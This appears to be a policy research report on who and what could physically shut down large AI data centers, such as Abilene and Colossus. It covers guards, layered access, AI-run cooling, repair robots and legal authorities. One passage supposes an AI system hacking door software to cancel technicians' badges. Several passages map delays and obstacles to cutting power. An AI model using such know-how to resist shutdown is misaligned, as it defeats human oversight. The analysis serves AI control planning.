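Guards commonly work for a contractor, while the data center's owner or tenant employs the managers who oversee them. Oracle has this arrangement at Abilene. Oracle's job posting *Head of Data Center Physical Security Operations* describes a manager who oversees contract guards but has no direct reports. Two other Oracle postings cover related jobs. *Physical Security Operations Manager*, posted in June 2026, describes a manager who runs alarm monitoring across several campuses and deals with the police. *Security Manager, Data Center Physical Security Systems* (2024) describes the leader of an on-site team that repairs the security equipment.

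Oracle probably decides who enters the buildings it leases, and OpenAI would have to ask Oracle to let an engineer in. Crusoe may have separate guards for the gas plant and the construction gates.

Allied Universal and Securitas are two of the largest guard contractors. Securitas USA's *Scalable security solutions for the digital age* mentions one client with more than 300 data centers. Allied Universal's *National Data Center Security Solutions* (2025) advertises guards, access control and remote monitoring together. According to its *Delivering Integrated Security Systems for a National Data Center Operator*, the company also designed and installed the security systems at 25 hyperscale sites in 14 states. A client that bought all three services would depend on one contractor for both the guards at its doors and the system that unlocks the doors.

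Clients can replace an entire guard force by changing contractors. Facebook did this at its US data centers in 2017, when it replaced Security Industry Specialists (SIS) with G4S, and SIS prepared to lay off its guards (Stand for Security, *Security Industry Specialists (SIS) loses contract at Facebook*, 2017). Allied Universal bought G4S in 2021.

Guards earn much less than the people who run the power equipment. Allied Universal's *Security Officer Unarmed* (2026) offers $28.50 an hour at a data center in Sterling, Virginia, about half of what Crusoe pays a control-room operator. ZipRecruiter's *Security Guard Data Center* gives a national average of $39,591 a year, or about $19 an hour. Heslin and Lawrence warn that low pay may be a security risk, though contractors check guards' backgrounds before the guards start work.

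### How many guards, and whether they are armed

Technology companies rarely publish the size of their guard forces. One European operator of four shared data centers told Heslin and Lawrence that it generally had two guards on duty at each site at all hours, though the number depended on the site's size and the customers' demands. Keeping two guards on duty around the clock takes about ten full-time guards.

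Large campuses may have far more guards. Milton Plet, a senior vice president at Securitas USA, says that some clients need "hundreds of officers per data center across multiple regions". If one site had 200 guards, about 41 would be on duty at any time, more than the night crew of 37 estimated earlier for Abilene. But Plet was promoting the company's ability to recruit, and his figure could be a client's total across many sites. Construction could also explain some high numbers, since a half-built campus has more gates to watch and thousands of workers passing through them.

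Most guards are unarmed, especially outside the United States, and are trained to call the police if a conflict seems likely. But one North American financial company told Heslin and Lawrence that it used armed guards at some sites, and the Department of the Interior's *Data Center Operations* describes armed guards on duty at all hours. More companies may start using armed guards. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reports that some former officials and industry insiders want security closer to that of nuclear plants.

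For now, a serious threat quickly becomes a matter for local police. Goldenberg (2026) argues in *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* that police chiefs and sheriffs need to be included in planning and that the industry needs to help with their training. In November 2026, someone phoned in a shooting threat to a data center campus in Georgia. Police investigated, but the facility's management decided to evacuate part of the campus, according to WSB-TV's *Shooting threat called in at Georgia data center facility* (2026). An evacuation leaves the servers running, with fewer people on site who could shut them down.

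### From the gate to the switchgear

Data centers control entry in layers. The details vary, but a large site usually works roughly like this:

| Layer | What a person meets there | Who normally gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | A guard or a remotely operated barrier, and a list of expected visitors | Staff, approved visitors and scheduled deliveries |
| Lobby | An identity check, a badge and often a "man trap", a pair of doors that never open together | Anyone with a badge or an approved visit |
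| Data hall | A badge reader, often with a PIN or a fingerprint or iris scan | Hardware technicians and others with work there |
| Electrical rooms | A badge reader or lock that accepts fewer people | Critical facilities technicians and approved specialists |

Some power equipment is outside these inner layers. Generators and even substations often stand in fairly open areas of the site, so a person who has passed the gate may be able to reach them without entering the building.

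Guards can enter most of a data center, but not all of the rooms that hold power equipment. At a North American healthcare company, they could enter about 75% of the facility but, for their own safety, not some of the critical power rooms. The company also monitored every emergency power-off button. *Data center security* (Ascierto and Traver, 2021), another Uptime report, recommends cameras on the buttons and a double interlock to prevent accidental presses. A guard who wanted to stop the servers would therefore have few ways to do it. Guards' ordinary tasks also include keeping unqualified people away from the button.

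Managers, not guards, normally decide whose badge opens which door. In one fairly typical case, the data center manager reviews every request, and then the security or IT manager sets the level of access. At a European technology company, each request also goes to a security team elsewhere. Some sites give guards a larger role. Sunstates Security's *Technology Centers Security Officer Services* advertises officers who help assign permissions "in real time".

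Removing access is faster than granting it. At some sites, the system updates or cancels a badge automatically when the personnel department records a change in someone's employment. A company that expected a technician to disobey could therefore lock that person out of the switchgear room remotely. Canceling a badge works less well against someone already in the room or someone with a metal key, which trusted staff at the healthcare company had.

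Visitors usually need an escort, who may be their host, a guard or a technician. Some operators let trusted contractors work alone after training, or after someone has walked them to the right place. One facility admits outside maintenance workers only when its own engineers are there, because it doesn't let outsiders switch equipment. If a site has only two guards and one takes a visitor to a distant hall, the other has to watch both the entrance and the cameras.

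In a shared data center, the layers also divide control between the landlord and the tenants. A tenant can keep even the landlord's senior staff out of its data hall, but the landlord's technicians could cut the tenant's power without entering the hall.

### Post orders

Guards follow post orders, which are written instructions for a particular position, such as the main gate or the lobby desk. The orders typically list who may enter, what identification to check, how to respond to each kind of alarm and whom to call. Companies rarely publish them because they would help an intruder.

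The guard company and its client usually both help write the guards' orders. The European operator with four data centers worked with its guard contractor on security documents that included "guard assignment instructions" and separate annexes for each site. Other clients dictate more of the detail. Los Angeles County's contract for guards at its mental health department specifies what they must write in their daily reports. The contract isn't for a data center, but it shows how closely a client can define the work of guards it doesn't employ.

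The client usually decides who may enter, and the guard company's supervisors make sure that guards apply the rules. This division also suits clients that don't want to become joint employers of the guards.

Guards' post orders make access easier for people with an ordinary reason to be on site. A critical facilities technician with a valid badge could probably walk to the switchgear at 3 a.m. without explaining why. If OpenAI sent an engineer to Abilene at the same hour to shut down a model, the engineer would probably have to wait at the gate while the guard called someone at Oracle. One financial company that Heslin and Lawrence interviewed wanted 24 hours' notice of any visit.

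Guards also have little practice dealing with people who want to cut the power. Most incidents that operators described were minor, such as lost drivers, neighbors taking a shortcut over the fence, and customers sharing access cards. Ascierto and Traver report that in 27 years of collecting incident reports, Uptime had recorded no outages caused by sabotage. The reports come from organizations that work with Uptime, so they probably miss some cases, including those of people who pressed emergency power-off buttons on purpose. Even so, most guards will never have faced a technician with a valid badge who intended to switch off a data hall.

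### Firefighters, police and inspectors

Some visitors can't give notice. Post orders typically treat them differently according to how urgent the visit is:

- **Firefighters** responding to an alarm go straight in. A guard opens the gate, directs them to the alarm panel and calls the facilities staff. The healthcare company had a separate gate for fire crews at each site, which staff could open remotely.
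- **Police** responding to an emergency also go in at once. If they come for another reason, the guard normally checks their identification, asks what they need and calls a manager, who may bring in the company's lawyers.
- **Inspectors** show their credentials and wait for a manager or an escort. Heslin and Lawrence note that officials who enforce building codes need to see more of a site than most visitors do, but that almost every facility escorts them throughout.

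The law, not the guard's post orders, determines whether these officials have a right to enter. The guard mainly affects how long they take to get in. An unarmed guard can keep an inspector waiting while a manager drives in, but could do little to stop officers determined to enter. Heslin and Lawrence report that armed forces visited one Uptime client's data center during a security crackdown, in a country they don't name.

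Once through the gate, officials would still need someone who knew the equipment to show them the right breaker. At night, the guard's call list might be the only way to find that person.

### When only the guards are there

At the data center Van Loo described, guards watched the alarms and phoned for technicians, which gave them unusual influence over any emergency. Nobody made regular rounds to look for problems, so if a guard misread an alarm or couldn't reach a technician, the equipment had to run without human help. Van Loo warned that even in a highly automated building, a single fault often spreads until a person has to step in.

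Guard companies still offer this kind of monitoring. Sunstates, for example, advertises officers who watch alarms and air-conditioning systems, though a client could use these officers to support technicians rather than replace them.

How long help would take to arrive depends mostly on where the technicians live. Oracle's 50-mile limit at Abilene could mean an hour's drive, though that campus has night technicians, so it shouldn't have to depend on guards in this way. At a site that does, an order to cut the power at night could take an hour or more to carry out, even if everyone agreed with it.

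### Robots, drones and automatic doors

Robot dogs have begun to patrol some data centers. Spot, made by Boston Dynamics, costs $175,000 to $300,000, according to Fortune (2026). It can walk the perimeter, map a site and look for hazards such as leaks. Ascierto and Traver also list drones that launch when a motion alarm sounds.

ASIS International's *Lessons Learned from Letting the DroneDogs Out* explains that these robots send information to a person, typically in a security operations center, who starts any response. A robot at the door of a switchgear room could record a technician going in but would have no good way to stop them.

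Robot makers hope to replace some guards. An executive at Ghost Robotics, quoted in eWeek's *Meet the $300K Robot Dogs Guarding Massive Data Centers*, puts the cost of a guard at about $150,000 and suggests using one guard and a robot instead of two guards. That figure is high for one person, since a full-time guard at the Sterling rate of $28.50 an hour earns about $59,000 a year. At that wage, a Spot would take three to five years to save its purchase price. If it could replace a round-the-clock patrol, which costs about $250,000 a year in wages, it would pay for itself in about a year. Neither estimate includes the robot's upkeep or the guards' benefits.

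Sales of security robots still look small. *This $17 Million Robot Security Deal Might Be The Biggest Ever* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a contract for Asylon, which uses Spot robots for security patrols. The contract isn't specific to data centers. At the prices Fortune gives, $17 million would buy 57 to 97 robots if all of it went toward hardware.

Hiring has grown as the robots have spread, so the robots seem so far to be adding to the guards more than replacing them. But the job postings also include managers and engineers, and there are many more data centers than in 2020, so the number of guards at each site could be falling. Plet says every client asks how to cut security costs. Plet also expects a shift toward "dark" data centers, which run with few or no people on site and where guards come only when something happens.

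Automatic doors and gates may matter more than robots. A technician whose badge has stopped working can explain the problem to a guard at the door and may be let in. If software controls the door and the nearest guard is in an office elsewhere, the technician depends on whoever runs that software. An AI system that had broken into the software could cancel the technicians' badges without having to persuade a guard, although a guard on site with a metal key could still let them in.

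## What has been automated, from cooling to repairs

Data centers used automatic controls long before the AI boom. The building management system, which runs the cooling and other building equipment, starts pumps and changes fan speeds according to rules that engineers wrote. Some companies now use AI to choose the settings, and a few are testing robots for repairs. How much this affects a possible shutdown depends on whether it removes the crew from the building, which automating most repairs might do but automating the fans does not.

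### How AI manages cooling

The best-known system belongs to Google and its AI lab DeepMind. It chooses setpoints, the target values that ordinary controllers then try to maintain, such as the temperature of the chilled water. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. The system takes readings from thousands of sensors in the cooling equipment.
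2. Neural networks, programs that learn patterns from past data, predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards combinations that would break the operators' safety limits, along with any whose effects it can't predict confidently.
4. It picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it to the data center.
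5. The local control system checks the instruction against its own limits and carries it out.

Suppose the AI finds that slightly warmer water would let the chillers use less power. Step 3 blocks the change if the prediction shows a data hall getting too hot. If the prediction is wrong, the local system still rejects any setting outside its permitted range. If conditions still go past the limits, separate monitoring ends AI control.

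Operators can also end AI control at any time. The cooling then returns to older, simpler automation with fixed rules, which the operators can adjust themselves.

At first the AI only gave advice. In *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, Evans and Gao (2016) describe training one group of networks to predict the building's energy efficiency and two more groups to predict its temperature and pressure over the next hour. Operators reviewed the recommendations and entered the settings themselves. According to Gamble and Gao, the operators found that this took too much effort and asked whether they could get similar savings without it. By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly at several Google data centers. Operators no longer reviewed or entered each change before it took effect.

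### How much energy it saves

In the 2016 test, the AI cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. Evans and Gao report that this reduced the building's overhead, the energy used by everything except its computers, by 15%. Engineers measure a building's efficiency by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy it uses divided by the energy its computers use. A building with a PUE of 1.12 has an overhead of 12%, so a 15% cut in overhead would lower its PUE to about 1.10. The 40% and 15% figures are consistent if cooling made up about three eighths of the overhead.

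Under the AI's direct control, savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months as the system collected more data. Google kept the AI within a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. The AI still found methods that surprised the staff, such as using winter weather to make the water colder than usual.

The 40% and 30% figures don't measure quite the same thing, since the later one compares energy use per unit of cooling with past performance. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns more generally that reported savings aren't always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could achieve.

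### Trials in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of the method. It describes tests of a similar system outside data centers, on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Reinforcement learning trains software by rewarding it for good results, in this case for using less energy.

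Each trial lasted three months. The AI ran the cooling plant on alternate days, and a rule-based controller from Trane, a building equipment company, ran it on the others. The researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and excluded the two hours after each handover. With the AI in control, cooling used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the other building.

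At each step, the software considered 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, some of which turned equipment on or off. It had to obey 59 limits on the settings themselves and 24 on their results. To judge the results, it used several networks that the researchers had trained separately, and treated disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. It kept a combination only if

μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the average prediction, σ measures how much the networks disagree, α is the degree of caution and u is the limit. Suppose the limit on a water temperature is 45°F and α is 2. An average prediction of 44.2°F passes if σ is 0.3, because the cautious estimate is 44.8°F. If σ is 0.5, the estimate rises to 45.2°F and the software rejects the combination.

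The limits were hard to write down because facility managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable but had never had to list every rule in advance. Some of the rules they gave conflicted, leaving the AI with no permitted setting. In the old data, Trane's controller had rarely varied some settings, so the networks learned to ignore them. The AI kept within the limits on results about as often as Trane's controller did, but only after engineers and plant staff had spent a lot of time on these problems.

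*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that two field experiments aren't a broad rollout. It also doesn't count Google's data center system as reinforcement learning without a public first-hand source. But Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, call their core method similar to the one in Google's data centers. What the software is allowed to change matters more here than the label, and both systems controlled real equipment without a person approving each step.

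### What companies run now

Google's detailed account dates from 2018, and the system may have changed considerably since. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes software that sets how much air the fans supply to the servers. Meta trained it in a simulation of the building, because experimenting on a live data center could overheat the servers. The simulation can also include weather that has never occurred at the site.

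In a pilot that began in 2021, Meta's software directly set the airflow at one group of data centers. The pilot cut supply-fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% while keeping temperatures within the permitted range. Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that Meta has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centers. Most of its newest AI data centers are cooled by liquid, so the best-documented version of the system runs mainly in older kinds of buildings.

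There is also some evidence from liquid-cooled AI sites, but it comes from Phaidra, which sells AI control systems. Phaidra tested its software with Nvidia and with CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, including on a cluster that was training language models. Cooling demand can jump suddenly there, whereas Luo and colleagues describe it as fairly stable in Google's data centers. Phaidra says its software reduced temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned conventional controllers. If a jump in demand would have pushed the coolant 4 degrees past its target with a conventional controller, the overshoot would be about 1 degree with Phaidra's software. In March 2026 Phaidra and CoreWeave were extending the system to the rest of CoreWeave's liquid-cooled data centers.

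An academic test gives some independent support for AI control of cooling, though the test was on air cooling. Zhan et al. (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran their software for 2,000 hours in a large working data center. The software saved 14% to 21% of the cooling energy without breaking any safety limits.

Language models help operators find information. Phaidra offers a tool that takes questions in ordinary language and searches the building management system, power monitoring software and equipment manuals for answers. The company says that research that took days or weeks now takes minutes. In September 2026, Aligned Data Centers adopted Phaidra's Prism, an AI assistant for operations staff. Donnellan and colleagues report that some of the largest suppliers of data center management software are also adding language models to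 their products. A tool that only answers questions can't control equipment directly, but a tired technician might act on a wrong answer.

### Four kinds of work

Progress varies widely between monitoring, changing settings, switching power equipment and physical repair.

| Task | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Sensors and software watch the equipment continuously and raise alarms; AI tools help rank them | Work out what an unfamiliar alarm means, and go to look |
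| Changing settings | Fixed rules run most equipment; AI chooses cooling settings at some sites | Set the limits, handle exceptions and take back control |
| Switching power equipment | Relays open breakers on a fault, and transfer switches bring in the generators | Plan and carry out switching for maintenance, by hand or by remote command, and lock equipment off |
| Physical repair | Robots move racks and track inventory at some sites; robots that handle cables and parts are on trial | Almost all repairs |

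Monitoring is the most automated task. The robot dogs that Fortune describes extend it to places without fixed sensors. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) lists patrols, environmental sensing and remote assistance as the main jobs of robots in working data centers.

A data center can switch automatically from the grid to its generators with nobody on site, and some owners start and stop gas turbines from another city. The automatic switching follows fixed rules meant to protect the equipment and keep the servers on. The AI systems at Google, Meta and CoreWeave described above manage cooling, and there is little sign that companies let AI decide when to open a large breaker.

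Software that controls cooling still has some indirect power over the servers, which can't run for long without cooling. Automated cooling could also interfere with a deliberate shutdown. If a technician turned off a chiller to stop the servers, the controller might start another one, as it would after an ordinary failure. The technician would first have to take the equipment out of automatic control.

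### Repair robots

Meta's trials are the best-reported attempt to automate repairs. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on WIRED's interviews with current and former Meta workers, describes three kinds of robot:

- Two robots from Watney Robotics, each with two arms, have practiced replacing network cables in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025.
- An arm made by Kinova turns servers off and on again.
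- Machines from ABB remove and reinsert components at Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, because a loose connection can make a part fail.

The Watney robots are still slower than human technicians and work under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. Such systems fill new AI data centers, where Meta is expanding fastest, so the robots are least useful there.

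Simpler robots that move racks and track inventory already work at several Meta sites, but they have trouble with corners and cables. Their cameras record only shades of gray, so they can't tell a green indicator light from a red one. According to tbreak, some robots also need people to open doors for them or guide them between buildings. Helen Oleynikova, who runs the company Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED there had been many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution".

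One Meta worker guessed that a robot that could reliably replace cables might eliminate up to 80% of the work in some roles, but no such robot exists yet. The estimate applies to hardware technicians, not to the critical facilities technicians who run the switchgear. Meta says it needs more skilled workers, and it has started programs to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year. If the robots succeed, a data center could lose many of its hardware technicians but keep most of the people who can open its large breakers.

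Losing hardware technicians would still matter, because they can switch off racks and notice when something looks wrong. A robot that restarts servers could also turn them off, but it would follow the commands of whoever controlled its software.

Microsoft is also developing robots that clean optical fibers and handle cables and transceivers, the small devices that connect fibers to computers. Data Center Dynamics' *Google tests robots for managing data center hard drives and equipment* reports that Google is interested in using robots to move AI racks, which are much heavier than ordinary ones. Google's job posting for a *Principal Engineer, Data Center Hardware Robotics* covers robots for installing, repairing and removing hardware. Its posting for a *Robotics Automation Technical Lead Manager, Platforms Infrastructure* mentions robotic arms and liquid-cooled AI equipment. The postings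 describe what Google wants to build but don't show how well it works so far.

### What operators would let AI do

Most data center operators are more cautious than Google and Meta. In Uptime's 2026 survey, Donnellan and colleagues asked operators which decisions they would let AI make if it had been adequately trained on past data. The table compares the operators' answers with those in *Global Data Center Survey 2025* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025).

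| Task | 2025 (630 operators) | 2026 (613 operators) |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predict maintenance needs | 70% | 65% |
| Draft operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Control equipment settings | 35% | 31% |
| Arrange staff shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

Operators are less willing to use AI the more directly it would control equipment. Fewer than a third would let it choose settings such as cooling temperatures, even within fixed limits, though Google did this in 2018. Only about one in six would let it make configuration changes, the category closest to switching power equipment. The 2025 report says most operators saw AI software capable of controlling equipment as an unacceptable risk.

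The changes since 2025 are too small to establish a trend. Even if both groups were random samples, chance could produce differences of about five percentage points in the upper rows and three in the last one. A separate question about benefits showed a clearer change, with the share who expected AI to reduce human error falling from 51% to 40%. Donnellan and colleagues think this caution is probably a reaction to reports of AI errors in other businesses.

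The survey covers the whole industry, including banks, government agencies and telephone companies. About three quarters of respondents had no racks drawing 30 kilowatts or more, and racks of the latest AI chips need far more than that. The survey also counts each response equally, however large the data center. A few technology companies run much of the world's AI computing, so AI could control the cooling for a large share of that computing even if most operators refused to use AI this way.

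### The case for unstaffed sites

The case for "lights-out" data centers, with nobody inside, is based on cost, spare equipment and the shortage of technicians. If spare equipment keeps the servers running when a part fails, a technician can replace the part later. Ascierto (2021), in *Data center staff on-site*, expected this approach to spread first to small data centers near their users, known as edge sites. Workers with little special training would visit to swap parts, following instructions from experts elsewhere.

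Larger sites have been slower to operate without crews. Ascierto noted that the industry had talked about self-repairing systems for at least a decade without achieving them. The operator of one very large data center, leased mostly to hyperscale companies, planned to reduce staff through automation but expected that it would always need people on site around the clock to meet its promises to customers.

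Other operators said much the same in a discussion before 2025. None of the four participants expected to run an unstaffed site, according to Uptime Institute's *Data Center Staffing in the Age of Automation*. One already had a single technician on duty outside working hours, because staff could see every system remotely but still needed someone on site to act on what they saw. Four people are a tiny sample, but their reasons, such as repairs and customer contracts, are likely to apply at many sites.

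Van Loo gave the strongest practical reason for keeping people, which is that faults can spread. Spare equipment helps less when one event disables many machines or the backup fails too. The voltage dip in Sydney, for example, left 13 chillers for workers to restart by hand. Better controls might have restarted more of them automatically, so that job may disappear, but engineers can't prepare an automatic response to every combination of faults.

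At the largest AI sites, removing the crew would also save little compared with what an outage could cost. If each of the estimated 37 people on the night crew at Abilene earned $50 an hour, their wages would total $1,850 an hour. Anthropic pays about 900 times that much per hour to rent computing at Colossus. Those are different sites, and wages aren't the full cost of employing people, but the gap is so large that a crew would pay for itself by preventing even an occasional short outage. Owners of giant campuses therefore have more reason to use automation to help scarce workers than to replace them.

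Small sites are more likely to end up with no workers on site, and they could still host a dangerous AI agent. If nobody was there, the power would stay on until someone sent a remote command or drove to the building.

### Fewer specialists and fading skills

Automation can make a crew less capable even if its size stays the same. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) says AI tools might simplify some roles and help companies fill entry-level jobs faster, but could also cause workers to lose skills. A technician who has always followed the software's advice may not know what to do when the software is wrong or unavailable.

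In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the AI depended on facility managers who could recognize an unsafe situation that no written rule covered. They had learned this by running the equipment themselves. If software makes the routine decisions, their successors may get less practice, and so may be worse at setting the software's limits or knowing when to take back control. This risk is plausible, but Uptime's warning is about the future, and there is little direct evidence yet that data center crews are losing skills because of AI.

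Some workers complain that their employers "no longer want people who can think independently," according to Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* (2026).

The shift away from specialists began before the current AI tools. Ascierto found that in 2021 outside contractors did most major maintenance, while the technicians on site escorted them, watched the equipment and responded to emergencies. One participant in Uptime's discussion said combining specialist jobs into broader ones had cut staff by a third across a group of data centers.

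These generalists still learn to switch and isolate equipment, the same skills a crew would need to stop the servers. Having fewer of them could matter more than losing specialist knowledge. If the owner requires two people for switching, a technician working alone at night would have to wait for help or break the rule.

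## Who can order the power off, and how such orders have been carried out

Several people and institutions can lawfully order a data center's power off, from the company that leases the building to a federal judge. Most of them can't cut the power themselves and need someone on site, at a utility or in a remote operations center to open a breaker or stop a generator. The table shows the usual arrangement in the United States.

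| Who gives the order | Basis | Who receives it | Can the issuer act with nobody on site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site managers | Ownership or an operating contract | The crew on shift | Yes, where the equipment accepts remote commands |
| Tenant | Lease or service contract | The landlord's or contractor's supervisors, unless the tenant runs the equipment | It can stop its own computers by software, but often not the power |
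| Utility or grid operator | Terms of service, grid rules and state law | Often nobody on site | Yes, but only for power from the grid |
| Fire commander | State and local fire law | Facilities staff and the utility | Only for grid power, through the utility |
| Court | Its power to issue injunctions | The companies named in the order | No |
| Environmental or safety regulator | Pollution, workplace safety and building laws | The company's managers | Rarely |
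| National government | Emergency laws | Company executives or the grid operator | Only for grid power, through a utility |

### Managers and tenants

A site manager can order the power off most directly, by telling the critical facilities technicians or the control-room operator, who take instructions from that manager every day.

A tenant that runs the power equipment in its building is in the same position. Other tenants have to ask the landlord, whose contract probably covers keeping the power on in much more detail than turning it off. Data center landlords typically promise a certain level of reliability and owe the tenant money if they miss it. A night supervisor asked by phone to cut the power would therefore want to know that the caller had the authority to waive that promise.

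A company that only rents computing capacity, as Anthropic does at Colossus 1, can stop its own software but probably has no right to direct the people who operate the switchgear.

### The utility, the grid operator and Senate Bill 6

An electric utility can disconnect a customer under its terms of service. In Texas, it can do so without notice if it knows of a dangerous condition, but it normally warns a customer before disconnecting them for an unpaid bill.

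ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, can also order power cut off. It has to keep supply and demand in balance at every moment, so if supply falls short, it can order "firm load shed", which means cutting off customers who haven't agreed to it. In February 2021, during a winter storm, it ordered cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts. ERCOT's control room instructs the transmission utilities, whose operators open breakers at substations by remote command. They can do this without anyone at the data center agreeing or answering a call.

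Senate Bill 6, which Texas enacted in June 2025, prepares the grid for customers the size of an AI campus. It covers sites that draw at least 75 megawatts, a threshold that the state's Public Utility Commission can lower. Its main provisions on cutting demand are these:

- Before a large customer connects, the utility must have a procedure, and any equipment it needs, for cutting that customer's supply during firm load shed. The utility should coordinate the cut with the customer where it can.
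- In a grid emergency, ERCOT can have large customers with backup generators either start them or reduce their demand. It has to use the other resources available in the market first.
- ERCOT must also set up a service that pays large customers who volunteer to reduce demand when it expects an emergency.
- A new large customer that wants to draw power directly from an existing plant on the grid needs the commission's approval. The commission can require it to cut its demand when ERCOT says so.

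The commission writes the detailed rules, with separate proceedings for connection standards, demand reduction and sites shared with existing plants. The requirement for cutoff equipment applies to customers that connect after December 31, 2025. The first building at Abilene was running OpenAI's work by September 2025, so the requirement probably doesn't apply to it.

Senate Bill 6 gives ERCOT a way to deal with electricity shortages, but it doesn't let ERCOT disconnect a data center because of what the computers are doing. A site can satisfy ERCOT by switching to its own generators and keeping its servers running.

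### When the utility has nothing to disconnect

A utility cannot cut power to a site that generates all its own. Until Kilby, the gas plant planned for Microsoft in west Texas, gets a grid connection, ERCOT will have no breaker to open there, and shutting the site down would not relieve a shortage on the grid. Most duties under Senate Bill 6 arise when a site connects to the grid, so few apply to a site that never connects.

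The two Memphis data centers built for xAI differed in how much of their power a utility could cut off. By the end of summer 2025, Colossus 1 had power from both its own turbines and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, according to NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026). The local utility had discussed up to 1.1 gigawatts of grid power for Colossus 2, but as of May 2025 it had no final request from xAI. Colossus 2 then ran on the Southaven turbines, so a utility could have cut off part of the supply at Colossus 1 but none of it at Colossus 2.

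At a site like Colossus 2, the gas supplier is the only outside company that could interrupt the gas supply without sending anyone in. Under its contract and safety rules, it can close a valve over a leak or an unpaid bill, but it has no role in judging how a customer uses the power. Everyone else has to persuade the owner or send an order that the owner's staff will carry out.

### Firefighters in Strasbourg and the United Arab Emirates

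The officer in charge at a fire has the broadest authority to act at once. Most US states use some version of the International Fire Code, a model law that lets this officer direct whatever operations are needed to control the fire. The code also lets fire officials have a building's utilities disconnected to remove an immediate hazard. They can act without the owner's consent, but they need help from someone who knows the equipment.

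A fire at OVHcloud's data center site in Strasbourg, France, shows how long that can take. The fire broke out shortly after midnight on March 10, 2021. It destroyed one data center building and damaged another, but nobody was hurt. BEA-RI, the French agency that investigates industrial accidents, placed the start of the fire among the batteries and UPS equipment.

The local fire service's report on the operation, made public a year later, confirms the trouble with the electricity. Crews found electric arcs more than a meter long at the door of the power room. Isolating the supply took about three hours because of the building's design, including the lack of a single external switch that would turn everything off, and the danger of approaching live equipment in a fire. No one disputed the firefighters' authority, and the owner had every reason to help.

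On March 1, 2026, during the war with Iran, objects struck an Amazon data center in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Amazon later attributed the damage to drones. According to the company's status updates, the fire department shut off power to the building and its backup generators while it fought the fire, and Amazon had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

Amazon, which gave that account, didn't specify who operated which switch, so the firefighters may have cut the power themselves or directed the staff to do it. According to Amazon, an outside authority stopped both the main supply and the backup at a large cloud site, then controlled when the power returned. Amazon's customers lost service in that part of its network, but copies of their software in other buildings could keep running.

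The emergency was visible in both cases. A fire commander called to a building with no smoke, where an engineer said the software was dangerous, would have a much weaker legal claim to be in charge.

### Regulators, inspectors and courts

Regulators mostly act through written notices and orders. If an OSHA inspector finds workers in imminent danger, the inspector can ask the employer to remove the danger and warn the workers. If the employer refuses, the Labor Department has to ask a federal court for an order. Local building officials can be quicker, because model building codes let them have the utility disconnect a building that poses an immediate hazard, but this works only if a utility supplies the building's power.

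To stop a polluting power plant, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can issue an administrative order, impose a penalty or sue for an injunction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), a filing in the Southaven case. The EPA can do so even where a state runs its own permit program. If pollution poses an imminent and substantial danger to health and a lawsuit would be too slow, the Clean Air Act also lets the EPA issue a short-term emergency order.

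Private citizens can also sue over alleged violations of emission limits, generally after giving 60 days' notice. A court can then order the polluter to comply, pay penalties to the US Treasury, or both.

A court order binds the companies it names, along with their officers, employees and agents. It also binds anyone else who knows about the order and is working closely with them. This matters at sites where several companies share the work, such as Southaven, where the defendants are xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech but some of the turbine operators probably work for Solaris. If a judge ordered the defendants to stop the turbines, Solaris's operators couldn't safely ignore the order once they knew of it.

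A federal court can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without first hearing from the other side, if the harm would be immediate and irreparable. The order still reaches the plant through company lawyers and executives. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sent its notice about Southaven by certified mail to Elon Musk, other company officers, registered agents and several government officials, but to nobody at the plant's own address.

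A company that disobeys an injunction risks fines for contempt of court, and its managers can go to jail.

### National governments

The US government's emergency powers over electricity are mainly for keeping it flowing. In an emergency, the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order plants to run and utilities to connect or deliver power. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department allowed ERCOT to call on backup generators at data centers, which freed grid power for other customers and left the servers on.

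An older law, the Communications Act, lets the president close facilities for wire communication during a war or the threat of one. It is unclear whether an AI data center would count as such a facility.

The president could also call the head of the company. Large AI companies depend on federal contracts and permits, so an informal request might work faster than any of these laws. The request would pass through the same managers to the same crew, but it would have less legal force if someone objected.

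### How the turbines at Southaven kept running

The dispute over the Southaven turbines is about air pollution, and no official has tried to stop them because of the AI they power. But it is the best-documented attempt by outsiders to stop the main power supply of a large AI data center, and the turbines ran for more than a year while it continued.

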